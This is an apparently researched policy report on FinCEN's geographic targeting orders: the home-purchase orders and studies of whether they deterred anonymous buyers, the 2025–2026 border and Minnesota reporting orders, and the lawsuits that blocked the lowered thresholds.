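FinCEN began its first examination of a title insurer in July 2019, more than three years after the order took effect. It had checked some of the reports it received for errors, but had not checked whether insurers were filing all the required reports. It had picked five insurers to examine but set no dates for the other four.

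Nearly 38 percent of the reports filed between March 2016 and June 2019 did not name a beneficial owner in the correct field, although the order was meant to collect those names. FinCEN mostly blamed the form, which it had not designed for home purchases, and said that some insurers had put the name in another field, where analysts could still find it. Using an existing form had kept costs down for insurers but made the data somewhat worse.

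Many investigators learned about the reports late. FinCEN briefed some agencies at the start but only began contacting agencies systematically in mid-2018, on a new director's instructions. It held its first event to explain the data to them in October 2019.

The agencies GAO interviewed said the reports were useful, mostly as extra information in cases they had already opened. Each report linked a home to its owner on one form. Finding that link otherwise could take a search of several databases and sometimes a subpoena. But most agencies did not track how often they used the reports. One national task force said the reports had produced six to ten leads. Neither the FBI nor the federal prosecutors GAO interviewed knew of a case in which a report had led to the seizure of property. Some officials thought it was too early to judge, because investigations take years. FBI officials and prosecutors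 also believed that the order deterred launderers. Academic researchers have since studied in more detail whether it did.

FinCEN had planned to finish an evaluation of the order by mid-2019, but in March 2020 it could not say when it would finish. GAO concluded that without an evaluation FinCEN lacked the information to decide when to end the order or whether to replace it with a permanent rule. GAO recommended that FinCEN give its staff more direction on supervision, contact with law enforcement and evaluation for orders that it starts itself. FinCEN agreed and revised its procedures in February 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The revision gave FinCEN better instructions for future orders, but it was not an evaluation of this one, and FinCEN does not appear to have published the evaluation it had planned.

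### Whether any order is still in force

The last order ended on 28 February 2026, and FinCEN does not appear to have issued another by December. FinCEN (2025) says it chose that date because reporting under its national rule on home purchases was due to start the next day. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on 19 March. FinCEN has appealed, and filed a brief in August (MLex's *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says* (2026)).

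Some law firms and legal websites suggested that the targeting orders were still in effect. Foley, a law firm, wrote that they remained the main tool for these purchases, and an article on Mondaq said the system had "reverted back" to them. But striking down the national rule could not revive an order that had already expired, so FinCEN would have had to issue a new one. Das and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the orders had lapsed in February. In October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) listed renewals of the border and Minnesota orders but none for home purchases. FinCEN may have issued a confidential order, as it did in 2018, but there is no sign of one.

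Title insurers therefore no longer have to report these purchases, even in Manhattan and Miami. Investigators can't rely on a register of company owners instead. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners under a separate law, according to Morrison Foerster. Even a complete register would not have shown which homes each company bought.

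### A temporary order that lasted ten years

The home-purchase orders lasted exactly ten years from 1 March 2016, with a possible two-month gap in 2018. Das and colleagues describe them as permanent in practice because the 180-day limit was repeatedly renewed. Title insurers had to maintain staff and systems for the orders as they would for an ordinary regulation.

Renewal became routine. The November 2020 order was identical to the one before it, and FinCEN (2020) announced it by saying that the orders "continue to provide valuable data". FinCEN (2024) used the same words four years later and repeated the point for the last renewal in 2025. The standard in section 5326 is whether extra reporting is "necessary", which should be harder to show than value. Almost any report that names a property's owner has some value to an investigator, so orders could be renewed indefinitely if they only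 had to be useful.

The short terms made the orders easier to adjust. FinCEN could add wire transfers within weeks of getting the power and cut Manhattan's threshold by 90 percent without first publishing a proposal for comment. It could also gather evidence for a permanent rule. According to the law firm Cadwalader, FinCEN's director, Jennifer Shasky Calvery, said at the start that the orders could lead to permanent national reporting if they uncovered significant suspicious sales. By 2020 members of Congress had introduced bills to expand the orders, including one that would have made them national and permanent (Gibson Dunn, 2020). FinCEN adopted its own national rule in 2024, eight years after the first orders.

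In the 1990s, the New York order lapsed years before its permanent replacements were ready. This time FinCEN kept the temporary order in force until the day before reporting under the national rule began, but the court struck down the rule less than three weeks later. The order's expiry date had made little difference for a decade, but now the duty to report ended because FinCEN did not renew the order. FinCEN would have had to repeal a permanent regulation to end the same duty.

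## Studies of whether anonymous home buyers stopped, hid or moved

Two research teams have used the same database of American property records to test whether the home-purchase orders deterred buyers. The first found that cash purchases by companies fell by about two-thirds, while the second found no clear fall. The second result is more credible, because the first relied on a data field that went blank for many company buyers soon after the orders began. But the second study could easily have missed a small effect, and in most of its counties it studied an order that buyers could avoid by paying by wire transfer.

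### Comparing covered counties with others

Home purchases are easier to study than remittances because deeds are mostly public and the orders reached different counties at different times. Researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a covered county and subtracts the change over the same period in a county without an order. This removes anything that affected both places, such as a rise in interest rates. In this invented example, the order cut purchases by 10:

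| Cash purchases by companies | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered county | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Comparison county | 100 | 95 | −5 |

The method assumes that the covered county would also have lost five purchases without the order. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they check whether purchases in the two counties rose and fell together before the order.

The estimate can be wrong if the order also affects purchases in the comparison county. If the 10 missing buyers had moved there, that county would have ended with 105 purchases and the estimated effect would have doubled to 20, even though no purchases were lost overall. If the order had instead deterred 10 buyers in the comparison county as well, both counties would have ended with 85 purchases and the estimate would have been zero.

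### A fall of two-thirds

Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, used deeds collected by the property website Zillow. They could distinguish cash purchases from mortgaged ones in 17 states and Washington, D.C. For their main estimate, they fitted one line to weekly purchases before the first order took effect in March 2016 and another to weekly purchases afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, needs no comparison county.

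A 2018 article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, estimated that the value of companies' cash home purchases fell by 66 percent, or $45 billion a year. That was about 7 percent of all spending on homes in the sample. The estimate depended on how many weeks were included. With a window chosen by a statistical rule, the fall was more than a third smaller than with a window of one year on either side, and only weakly distinguishable from zero.

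Purchases fell just as clearly in places without an order, and the extension to more counties in August 2016 had little further effect. Hundtofte and Rantala suspected that buyers everywhere feared further regulation, perhaps imposed in secret. FinCEN did issue a secret order in 2018, so the fear was reasonable. But it's surprising that an order covering expensive homes in two counties would scare off most company buyers across 17 states, especially when buyers in those two counties could still avoid a report by wiring the money.

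Ali Ozdagli, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, raised other doubts when he discussed the paper at a conference. In *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, he pointed out that buyers had not rushed to complete their purchases, even though FinCEN had announced the order almost seven weeks before it took effect. He also asked why the fall was so large when only about 30 percent of the reported purchases involved someone already named in a suspicious activity report. Perhaps the other buyers had taken out mortgages.

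Overall home sales in Miami-Dade hardly changed, according to the Miami Herald, and one estate agent there had seen more cash purchases. Rantala told the paper that the money wasn't necessarily leaving the market and that buyers "might be finding other ways".

### Company buyers with no code

Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, traced the fall to how Hundtofte and Rantala had used a two-letter code for buyer type in Zillow's database. The pair had counted a buyer as a company only if the code was "CO" and had dropped purchases where it was blank. Between 2015 and 2019, the code was blank for 46 percent of company buyers but for less than 1 percent of individuals.

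Dropping these purchases was a problem because the share of buyers with blank codes rose sharply in 2016, then levelled off at about 12 percent. Companies made up 14 percent of buyers but roughly nine in ten of the blanks, so by a rough calculation about three-quarters of company buyers eventually had no code. If few codes were blank before 2016, the missing codes are enough to produce a fall as large as the one Hundtofte and Rantala reported, even if no company stopped buying. The missing codes would also explain why purchases seemed to fall in counties without an order, since the rise in blanks was nationwide.

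Buyers probably didn't leave the code blank to hide. Zillow or its suppliers appear to have assigned it after the sale, and many of the names without a code still ended in "LLC" or "Inc". Sellers' codes went missing even more often, although the orders never required anyone to identify a seller's owners.

Collin and colleagues instead searched the buyers' names for words like these. They found 4.5 million purchases by companies, compared with 2.6 million using the code, and the sudden drop largely disappeared. However, Hundtofte and Rantala had reported that searching names for "LLC" gave similar results to using the code. Collin and colleagues understood that search to cover only purchases that already had a code. If it also covered purchases with a blank code, their explanation would be weaker.

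### No clear fall in the larger study

Collin and colleagues then compared 18 covered counties with more than 200 others between 2015 and 2019. They left out counties with few sales or poor records, including Honolulu and the Texas counties under the orders. Counties that came under an order later served as comparisons until their own order was announced, which helped because few places resemble Manhattan. The researchers also adjusted for each county's economic output and typical home price. As a check, they ran the same analysis on individuals buying with mortgages, whom the orders should not have affected.

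The table converts their main estimates into approximate percentages. All cover the 12 months after an announcement.

| Number of purchases | Estimated change | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies paying cash, all prices | −4% | −18% to +12% |
| Companies paying cash, covered price bands only | +3% | −8% to +15% |
| The same, Miami-Dade and Manhattan in 2016 only | −36% | −57% to −4% |
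| Individuals with mortgages, all prices | −6% | −23% to +16% |
| Trusts paying cash | −18% | −36% to +6% |
| Companies with loans from banks with a record of violations | +5% | −19% to +37% |
| Companies with loans from foreign banks | −28% | −43% to −9% |

A fall of two-thirds is far outside the first two intervals. The researchers tested 144 combinations of sample, price range, time period and adjustments, and only four gave a statistically significant result. Chance alone would produce about seven if the combinations were independent, which they are not. The results changed little when the researchers dropped any one county or dated the last expansion from the secret order.

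The researchers also looked at companies more likely to be shells. Purchases by newly formed companies, and by companies from Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming, showed no clear overall change. Purchases by companies set up through mass formation agents rose by about 46 percent, although deterrence should have reduced them. This measure may be noisy, since the researchers could match only 12.7 million of the 17.8 million entity names in the deeds to company registers.

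### Effects the study could have missed

In Miami-Dade, only 7 percent of companies' cash purchases were expensive enough for the first order to apply, though they accounted for 38 percent of the money spent. If all those buyers had stopped buying, the number of companies' cash purchases in the county would have fallen by only 7 percent. The estimate for covered price bands is therefore more useful than the one for all prices, but it is still consistent with a fall of up to 8 percent.

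Timing is a bigger problem. For 13 of the 18 counties, the 12 months studied ended before FinCEN closed the wire-transfer loophole in September 2017, so much of the null result concerns a weaker version of the order. The other five counties came under the public orders in November 2018, when wire transfers were included. The estimate for those five is a 5 percent rise, but the interval runs from a 21 percent fall to a 40 percent rise, which is too wide to show whether closing the loophole mattered.

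Miami-Dade and Manhattan are the main exceptions to the null result. Collin and colleagues thought some other shock had probably hit both markets around the time of the first order, because mortgage purchases there also seemed to fall. They then built a "synthetic" version of each county, a weighted mix of counties with a similar history that the orders did not cover, and again found that expensive purchases of all kinds had declined. The share of money spent by companies paying cash did not clearly fall.

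But by their own estimate, mortgage purchases in the two counties rose by 7 percent in the covered price bands, while companies' cash purchases fell by 36 percent. That looks more like an effect of the order. With bands of $500,000 instead, the fall shrinks to 15 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Two unusual counties aren't enough to settle this, but the first order may well have put off some buyers in Miami for a few months.

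The two teams also disagree about house prices. The missing codes can't explain this, because a price index doesn't depend on who bought the homes. ProMarket reported that prices in the top third of the market grew 4 to 5 percent less than expected in the year after the first order. Collin and colleagues estimated an effect of less than half a percent in every part of the market. The first team compared every county that was eventually covered to the rest of the country, starting in March 2016, so any slowdown in expensive cities would have looked like an effect of the orders. The second team dated the effect from each county's own announcement and adjusted for prices and economic output, which makes that mistake less likely.

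### Where anonymous buyers might have gone

The easiest evasion to look for is pricing a home just under the threshold. New York's "mansion tax" is only 1 percent of the price of homes costing $1 million or more, yet many more homes sell just below $1 million than just above it. Collin and colleagues found this pattern in their data but saw nothing similar at any of the five price thresholds FinCEN had used.

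The tax applies to every buyer, though, while probably only a minority of companies cared about being named. Until September 2017, those that did could wire the money instead of negotiating over the price. The test also can't detect a buyer who chooses several cheaper flats instead of one for $3 million. Hundtofte and Rantala looked for that and found no clear evidence, though their count of company buyers was faulty. In the New York remittance trade, where payments are much easier to split than homes, about half the money that left large transfers seems to have come back in small ones.

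They also found no clear move to neighbouring counties, such as from Miami-Dade to Palm Beach. The same data problem affects this test, but the second study indirectly supports the result. Buyers moving from covered counties to comparison counties would have exaggerated the estimated fall, as in the invented example, but that study found hardly any fall.

Cash purchases by trusts seem to have fallen, if anything, although trusts looked like an obvious way around the orders. This was especially so after November 2018, when the orders explicitly excluded them. The first team found a temporary rise in untargeted counties, but it counted only one of the eleven codes for trusts. FinCEN (2024) still covered trusts in its national rule, citing their abuse by criminals and corrupt officials.

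Some buyers could have taken a mortgage from a lender unlikely to ask many questions. However, the number of company purchases financed by banks with a record of violations rose by only about 5 percent, and purchases financed by foreign banks fell. The total value of purchases financed by the banks with violations did rise significantly, and taken literally the estimate means it almost tripled. That is hard to believe given the small rise in the number of purchases. It may have happened because the calculation treats a month that goes from no purchases to one as an enormous increase in value. Both groups of banks had reporting duties of their own, so neither test covers loans from private lenders without such duties. Under the last version of the order, a loan from one of those lenders would not have exempted a purchase from reporting.

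Buyers could also have avoided a report by going without title insurance. Collin and colleagues could check for this in only six counties, five in California and one in Nevada, and saw no drop in the use of title companies after the orders. They had no usable data for Miami or New York.

Buying in a person's own name is the most plausible way around the orders and the least studied. ProMarket reported a rise in cash purchases by buyers other than companies, and cited a National Association of Realtors survey in which direct purchases by foreigners rose by more than 50 percent in the year after the first order. Some of these buyers could have previously used shell companies, but others may have been ordinary people taking the place of those who had. Collin and colleagues don't report a separate estimate for individuals paying cash. Even that estimate would not have shown who supplied the money,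 because a deed in a cousin's name looks like any other purchase.

Neither study measured whether money moved into commercial property, art, jewellery or cryptocurrency. The orders didn't cover commercial property, and the Zillow database mostly leaves it out. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks, which is the closest thing to a wider test, didn't change significantly in covered counties. But that number could stay flat if some launderers left while others began using banks.

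### Deterrence, evasion and privacy

People have many lawful reasons to buy a home through a company, such as limiting their liability, sharing ownership or keeping their address from the public. Hundtofte and Rantala reasoned that the orders shouldn't affect these buyers, because the reports go only to the authorities and the deed still shows only the company's name. On this view, any fall in company purchases measures buyers' demand for secrecy from the US government.

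But that demand comes from lawful buyers who distrust the government or fear a leak, and from people hiding assets from creditors or from tax officials at home, as well as from money launderers. Some lawful buyers might also have decided that buying through a company was no longer worth the paperwork. A fall in company purchases would therefore show that the orders changed behaviour, but not how many criminals they stopped.

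The lack of a clear fall is also ambiguous. There may have been too few launderers for their departure to show up in the totals. Collin and colleagues think it more likely that there were many, but weak enforcement gave them little reason to leave. They base this partly on the share of buyers already named in suspicious activity reports. The FBI's match of nearly 7 percent with its own cases is better evidence that the orders didn't deter everyone of interest to investigators. But if just as many had been deterred, the resulting fall would be too small for the study to rule out.

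Their evidence on compliance is also mixed. They counted at least 26,415 purchases that should have been reported by August 2019, against the 23,659 reports FinCEN had received, and concluded that insurers had reported at most 89 percent. Their count was missing purchases in Texas, so the true rate could be lower. But the count was based on price and would have included purchases that didn't require a report, such as those paid for by wire before September 2017, so the true rate could also be higher. Nobody routinely checked whether the owners named in the reports were the real ones, so a buyer could give a false name with little risk of being caught.

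British evidence suggests that revealing owners can change behaviour. *The End of Londongrad (2025)* examined a reform that required overseas companies holding British property to register their owners. Purchases by companies from tax havens fell compared with those by other foreign companies, even excluding the havens Russians favoured. The paper found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies, though some owners still hid their identities. The register covers the whole country and much of it is public, so it threatened anonymity more than a confidential report to FinCEN did.

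In *Wide-reaching regulation and tough enforcement critical for protecting U.S real estate*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which Szakonyi co-founded, cited the American null result in calling for wider regulation and tougher enforcement. That is a reasonable reading, but the study didn't compare strict and weak enforcement, so it can't show that tougher enforcement would have worked.

### Who owned the companies

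No outside researcher has been able to link purchases to their real owners on a large scale. The EU Tax Observatory's *The Mystery of Anonymous Investment in US Real Estate* (2024) found that in New York, Miami and Boston, the name in the property register often didn't show who was behind a purchase. In the Zillow database, 99.5 percent of companies gave an American address, so researchers can't identify the foreign-owned ones. They also can't follow a buyer who leaves the market, or tell whether a launderer gave up or used a relative's name.

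The data in both studies end by 2019, and nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the remaining six years of the orders. Those years would be a better test, because the $300,000 threshold and the rule on wire transfers were in force throughout. FinCEN has the owners' names from its reports and could look for the same people in other records. Collin and colleagues sent FinCEN detailed questions and a request for data in March 2020, but had received no answer when they published two years later.

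## The border and Minnesota orders of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses, the kind of business the New York order had covered, to report almost all cash transactions above $200 in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border. New York's threshold had been much higher, at $750. Over the next 18 months FinCEN raised the border threshold to $1,000, extended the order into Arizona and New Mexico, and then dropped Arizona and California. In February 2026 it started a separate order in Minnesota, aimed at stolen benefit money leaving the country. FinCEN does not appear to have said how many reports either order produced or what investigators learned from them. Most of the evidence on costs comes from businesses that sued to stop the border order, so it is probably biased in the opposite direction from the New York figures, which came almost entirely from officials.

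### Shops but not banks

FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2025) was in effect from 14 April to 9 September 2025. It covered 11 ZIP codes in San Diego and Imperial counties in California and 19 in five Texas counties. Every money services business there had 15 days to file a currency transaction report on any cash transaction of more than $200 and up to $10,000, whether the customer paid in or received the cash. Businesses therefore had to report customers who sent $300 to a relative, changed $250 into pesos or cashed a $600 pay cheque.

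Before finishing the transaction, the clerk had to check the customer's identification and copy its number onto the form. Writing "known customer" was not enough. FinCEN's filing system could still warn that a transaction covered by the order was below $10,000, and FinCEN told businesses to ignore the warning.

Banks kept their ordinary $10,000 threshold, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). Someone with an account could deposit $5,000 in cash at a branch without triggering a currency transaction report, while someone sending $201 from a nearby money transfer shop had to give an address and a Social Security or taxpayer number. FinCEN had left banks out of its 1997 proposal because examiners already visited them regularly, and the same argument could apply here. But in practice, the added reporting requirements fell on people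 without bank accounts.

The government said it had picked the ZIP codes using factors such as distance from the border and the number of currency transaction reports per resident, according to *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a ruling on the order by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. More than a million people lived in the covered area, and some covered ZIP codes were surrounded by uncovered ones. One in El Paso was ten miles from the nearest crossing, according to *FinCEN's Latest GTO Will Rechannel Illicit Funds Through New ZIP Codes*.

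### A threshold below the average transfer

FinCEN chose such a low threshold to counter structuring. An internal memo, which the US District Court for the Southern District of California examined, argued that a $200 threshold would catch nearly all the cash transactions that cartels could use to split up their money, while leaving out trivial amounts. The argument has some merit, because moving $1 million in transfers of $200 takes 5,000 of them, and a corrupt shop needs a plausible sender for each. But the memo did not give the typical size of suspicious or honest transactions, and its two examples of shops that split transfers to Mexico were in Sacramento and Atlanta, far from the border.

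The average remittance to Mexico in 2024 was $393, nearly twice the threshold. New York's planners had based their threshold on the size of an ordinary transfer and set it well above that amount.

| Order | Threshold | Average transfer | Threshold as a multiple of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 1996 | $750 | $320 (all foreign destinations) | 2.3 |
| Border, from April 2025 | $200 | $393 (to Mexico) | 0.5 |
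| Border, from September 2025 | $1,000 | $393 (to Mexico) | 2.5 |

Inflation makes the gap wider, since $750 in 1996 is worth roughly $1,600 today.

A family in Queens could keep sending $320 to Colombia without triggering a report, while a family in San Diego could avoid one only by sending about half the usual amount. The reports were also less informative. A $750 transfer to Colombia was unusual enough for a report on it to be useful to investigators, but most honest customers sending money to Mexico send about $390.

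The best-documented business under the order is Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop owned by Esperanza Gomez Escobar. Its average transaction was between $300 and $450, and Escobar estimated that at least 99 percent of its transactions were above the threshold. It had never handled a cash transaction over $10,000, so it had never filed a currency transaction report.

More than a third of its transactions were customers cashing cheques. The border order treated a worker cashing a pay cheque the same as a stranger bringing in cash, although the cheque already leaves a record at the employer's bank. The New York order applied only to money going to Colombia.

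### Five pages for each customer

The form is five pages long and has fields for the customer's occupation, phone number and email address, among other things. Estimates of how long it takes range from four minutes to 40. Novedades handled about 2,200 to 2,500 transactions a month, so the choice of estimate decides whether the order was a nuisance or a threat to the business:

| Minutes per report | Basis | Hours for 2,300 reports a month | Full-time staff |
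| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The shop's own example of what software might achieve | 153 | 1 |
| 8 | FinCEN's average, including large firms with automated systems | 307 | 2 |
| 24 | FinCEN's estimate for non-banks without automation | 920 | 5 |
| 40 | The estimate printed on the form | 1,533 | 9 |

The 24-minute estimate fits Novedades best because it had no automated system. Clerks would probably have become faster with practice, especially with regular customers, but the work would still have been far more than a shop with one person on duty could do.

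The Ninth Circuit cited 14 to 17 extra hours of work a day for Novedades, but the district court also cited Escobar's figure of more than 30. Both figures assume about 25 minutes per form. The lower one seems to count only cheques, spread over working days, while the higher one covers all the shop's business. Neither includes the time needed to explain the rule to customers.

The cost in money is harder to estimate. Another covered business expected to hire two people at $12 an hour, or about $4,200 a month if both worked full-time. The manager of an El Paso business said that software could cost up to $3,700 a month, and a clerk would still have to collect the customer's details. At $12 an hour, a form that takes 24 minutes to complete costs $4.80 in wages. A shop might be able to pass that on to someone sending $390, but it is probably more than the whole fee on a money order.

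Judge Kenneth Lee, who dissented from the appeals ruling, objected that Novedades had never disclosed its revenue or profit. Without those numbers, nobody could tell whether the extra cost would close the shop or only make it less profitable. He also noted that Escobar had considered raising her prices and that her lawyer said she had looked into software only "a bit". These objections are a fair criticism of the claim that the shop would close, but they do less to weaken the workload estimate, which rests mainly on FinCEN's own figures.

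The total number of reports is even less certain. The Texas Association for Money Services Businesses' *Plaintiff's Motion for Emergency Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) predicted that the association's members would go from filing an average of nine reports a week to over 50,000. About 90 shops the size of Novedades would file that many, so the forecast is possible, but the association was trying to stop the order and made the forecast before the order took effect. The association also predicted that dozens of family businesses would close and thousands of people would lose their jobs. Nobody seems to have published a count of actual filings or closures.

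FinCEN had expected little of this. In its memo, it acknowledged that covered businesses would have to file more reports, but called the burden "merely a reporting obligation". It predicted that fees would hardly change, because the order was temporary and banks would keep competing for customers.

### Customers who walked out

The order applied in San Diego for eight days before a judge suspended it. In that time, Escobar said, about 50 to 60 percent of the customers to whom she explained the requirement left without completing a transaction. Some feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals. Lee pointed out that the share of all customers lost may have been smaller, because others may have filled in the form without asking about it. Some of those who left might also have come back once they found the alternatives inconvenient.

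A second San Diego shop put its loss at 50 to 60 percent of its customers, while the El Paso manager said he had lost at least 15 percent of his business. A third business reported losing up to ten customers a day. All these figures come from people supporting the lawsuits, and they cover the first days or weeks, when confusion was probably greatest. But the government's lawyers accepted that there was evidence of harm and mainly disputed how serious and lasting it was.

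Many of the lost customers probably went to a shop in the next ZIP code. Escobar's customers told her they planned to do this, and one said a competitor not covered by the order had phoned to invite him over. A comparable shop outside the order was a five-minute drive away. A lawyer at the Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm that represented several of the shops, said that identical businesses a few minutes apart in El Paso also had different duties.

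In New York, by contrast, officials saw no large move to companies outside the order. The people leaving Novedades seem to have been mostly ordinary customers who didn't want to hand over their details, but a courier carrying drug cash could make the same five-minute drive. Former officials expected such moves before the order began, and one of them, Braddock Stevenson, advised businesses outside the 30 ZIP codes to watch for rapid series of transfers of $200 or less.

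FinCEN can't measure this displacement from the reports, because shops outside the order don't report small transactions. But a law enforcement database, the Transaction Record Analysis Center, holds over 337 million transactions that authorities subpoenaed from global money services businesses. It could show whether transfers fell in the covered ZIP codes and rose in neighboring ones, at least for the companies whose records it includes. The database also makes the order less necessary, since investigators could already look up many transfers without new reports.

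There is no comparable evidence that customers moved to banks. Many of Novedades' customers had low incomes and did not use banks, and one week of paperwork is a weak reason to open an account. Stevenson worried that the order could also affect undocumented workers. The Washington Post had reported a plan, which the White House had not confirmed, to give immigration officers the addresses of suspected undocumented migrants from tax records. Stevenson thought the government could combine those addresses with the order's data. A worker who feared this might send cash home with a friend instead, but nobody has measured whether this happened.

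Large traffickers may have had little need for the shops. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculated that moving $1 million would take about 2,564 average remittances. It noted that Chinese laundering networks could move millions without a dollar crossing into Mexico. Its study recommended a threshold of $1,000 to match Mexico's. FinCEN cited the study in its memo but adopted the $1,000 threshold only after courts had begun to block the $200 order.

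### Few signs of what the reports revealed

FinCEN said it aimed to find new leads and connect new people to existing cases. The businesses that sued argued that it couldn't turn so many reports into prosecutions, and the San Diego judge did not decide the point. The government blacked out the memo's entire "Analytic Plan" section before giving the document to the court.

If the Texas forecast of 50,000 reports a week was right, spending a minute on each would have taken about 21 people working full-time. The New York order had needed the equivalent of 30 staff even though agents filed very few forms. FinCEN doesn't have to read every report, because the forms go into a database that investigators can search by name. This makes the volume manageable and helps investigators who already have a suspect. Finding new suspects is harder, because an analyst must first work out which of many similar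 transfers looks suspicious.

When FinCEN revised the order in September 2025, its director, Andrea Gacki, said the reports would "continue to help" investigations. A year later, Treasury Secretary Bessent promised law enforcement "actionable data" in a FinCEN announcement. Neither statement included a count of reports or mentioned an arrest or seizure. Investigations take time, and agencies have reasons to keep open ones quiet, but Kelly and his colleagues gave Congress detailed results seven months after the New York order began. The border order had been running for almost 17 months when FinCEN reissued it in September 2026.

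### From ZIP codes to counties and back

| In force | Threshold | Places listed | Days to file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 April to 9 September 2025 | Over $200 | 11 ZIP codes in California, 19 in Texas | 15 |
| 10 September 2025 to 6 March 2026 | $1,000 | The same California ZIP codes; five whole Texas counties; two Arizona counties | 30 |
| 7 March to 2 September 2026 | $1,000 | The same, plus two more Arizona counties and three in New Mexico | 30 |
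| 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 | $1,000 | ZIP codes in the same Texas and New Mexico counties | 30 |

FinCEN (2025) presented the September 2025 version as a way to pursue illicit transactions while "mitigating burden on legitimate businesses". With the threshold at $1,000, most remittances no longer needed a report. Replacing scattered ZIP codes with whole counties in Texas also made it harder to avoid the order by driving a few minutes. But the order covered many more businesses, so it is unclear whether the total number of reports rose or fell.

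Splitting money to avoid reporting became easier again. Someone could send $9,000 unreported in ten transfers of $900, instead of the 45 transfers of $200 needed under the first order.

The higher threshold still covers some everyday transactions. Two weeks' work at $15 an hour pays about $1,200 before tax, so cashing the cheque could trigger a report. Rob Johnson, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, compared $200 to a cart of groceries and $1,000 to a month's rent (quoted in Wimer, 2025). The rent comparison is reasonable for people who pay in money orders, but the order is much less intrusive for families sending ordinary remittances.

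The table does not fully show the effects of court injunctions, which exempted all the listed businesses in California, but in Texas only those that had sued. A customer in El Paso could therefore avoid the form by choosing a business that had sued. FinCEN kept listing the California ZIP codes until September 2026, although the order had not applied there since April 2025.

In March 2026, FinCEN (2026) expanded the order to counties well away from the border, including Maricopa, which contains Phoenix; Bernalillo, which contains Albuquerque; and San Juan, at the northern end of New Mexico next to Colorado. There may be good intelligence reasons for including them, since drug money moves through inland cities too, but FinCEN did not give any in the order.

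FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), the current version, lists ZIP codes instead of counties, but it is closer to covering whole counties than to selecting a few neighbourhoods. It lists 144 ZIP codes in El Paso County, compared with six in the first order, and 210 across the five Texas counties, compared with 19.

FinCEN's actual retreat was removing Arizona and California from the order after the appeals court upheld the San Diego injunction in July. The California businesses were already exempt, so the main practical change was in Arizona. A lawyer quoted in the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) said that FinCEN was "finally walking back this illegal program". That overstates what happened in Texas, where businesses without an injunction have the same threshold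 as before.

### Minnesota

The Treasury issued the Minnesota order because it suspects that people defrauded state and federal programmes for those who lack housing, food or care, and sent some of the money abroad. It said the fraud may have cost the state billions of dollars. Since 12 February 2026, banks and money transmitters in Hennepin and Ramsey counties, which contain Minneapolis and St Paul, have had to report transfers of $3,000 or more to recipients or banks outside the United States.

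Suppose a company bills the state for meals it never served and wires $40,000 of the proceeds to an account overseas. Before the order, the bank only had to keep a record of the transfer, but now it must also send the details to FinCEN.

The bank must also state whether the money came from government contracts or benefit programmes. Someone laundering stolen benefits has a strong incentive to answer no, but investigators can compare the answer with the state's payment records, so a false answer may be more useful to them than a record of the transfer alone. When an honest contractor answers yes, investigators have another transaction to rule out.

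Including banks closes the most obvious gap in the border order. It also suits the suspected fraud, because government agencies usually pay by cheque or bank transfer and the fraudster never needs to handle cash. FinCEN could not have issued an order like this before Congress widened section 5326 in 2017.

The $3,000 threshold excludes most family remittances. It also matches the existing recordkeeping threshold, so businesses already collect much of the information. But banks handle many larger payments abroad that have nothing to do with benefits, such as a manufacturer paying a foreign supplier. Probably for this reason, FinCEN exempted some banks from recording or reporting transfers by certain categories of customer on 27 February, 15 days after the order took effect.

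In August the Treasury renewed the order for another 180 days, until about February 2027. The renewal kept the exemption and left the other reporting requirements unchanged, according to the Treasury's *Renews Order Requiring Enhanced Reporting When Money is Transferred Outside*. The announcement said the order would "continue to help" investigators find fraud proceeds sent abroad, but it didn't say how many reports had been filed, how much money had been recovered or how many cases had been opened. The "billions" referred to all the suspected fraud, only a portion of which had gone overseas.

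The Minnesota order has drawn far fewer public complaints than the border order, where shops submitted detailed accounts of lost customers and extra work. It may be less of a burden, or banks may prefer to raise problems with FinCEN privately. The meal company could avoid the order by splitting its $40,000 into 14 payments below $3,000, using a bank in a neighbouring county, or moving the money to another state before sending it abroad. The Treasury has not said whether it has seen any of these methods used.

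On 30 October FinCEN issued an alert about cross-border payments through money services businesses and a notice about criminals exploiting charities, as the Treasury announced further anti-fraud measures in Minnesota (Newsroom America). Both subjects closely match the order's, so reports filed under it may have contributed to the alert and notice.

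## Court rulings on lowered thresholds, 2025 and 2026

Every court that has ruled on the $200 border order has blocked it for at least some businesses. The judges thought FinCEN had probably made a general rule without asking for public comment, and that it had failed to consider important consequences. One judge also thought the order probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. In a separate case, a federal judge in Texas struck down FinCEN's permanent national rule on home purchases. FinCEN had asked for public comment on that rule, but the judge did not accept that it could treat a whole class of purchases as suspicious.

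### The lawsuits over the border order

| Court | Main dates | Whom the ruling protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western District of Texas, San Antonio (Texas Association of Money Services Businesses) | Blocked 11 April 2025; injunction 12 May | The businesses that sued |
| Southern District of California (Novedades y Servicios) | Blocked 22 April 2025; injunction 15 May | All covered businesses in San Diego and Imperial counties |
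| Western District of Texas, El Paso (Valuta) | Blocked 24 June 2025; injunction 22 July, renewed 6 October | The two businesses that sued |
| Ninth Circuit (Novedades y Servicios) | 13 July 2026, by two votes to one | Upheld the California injunction |
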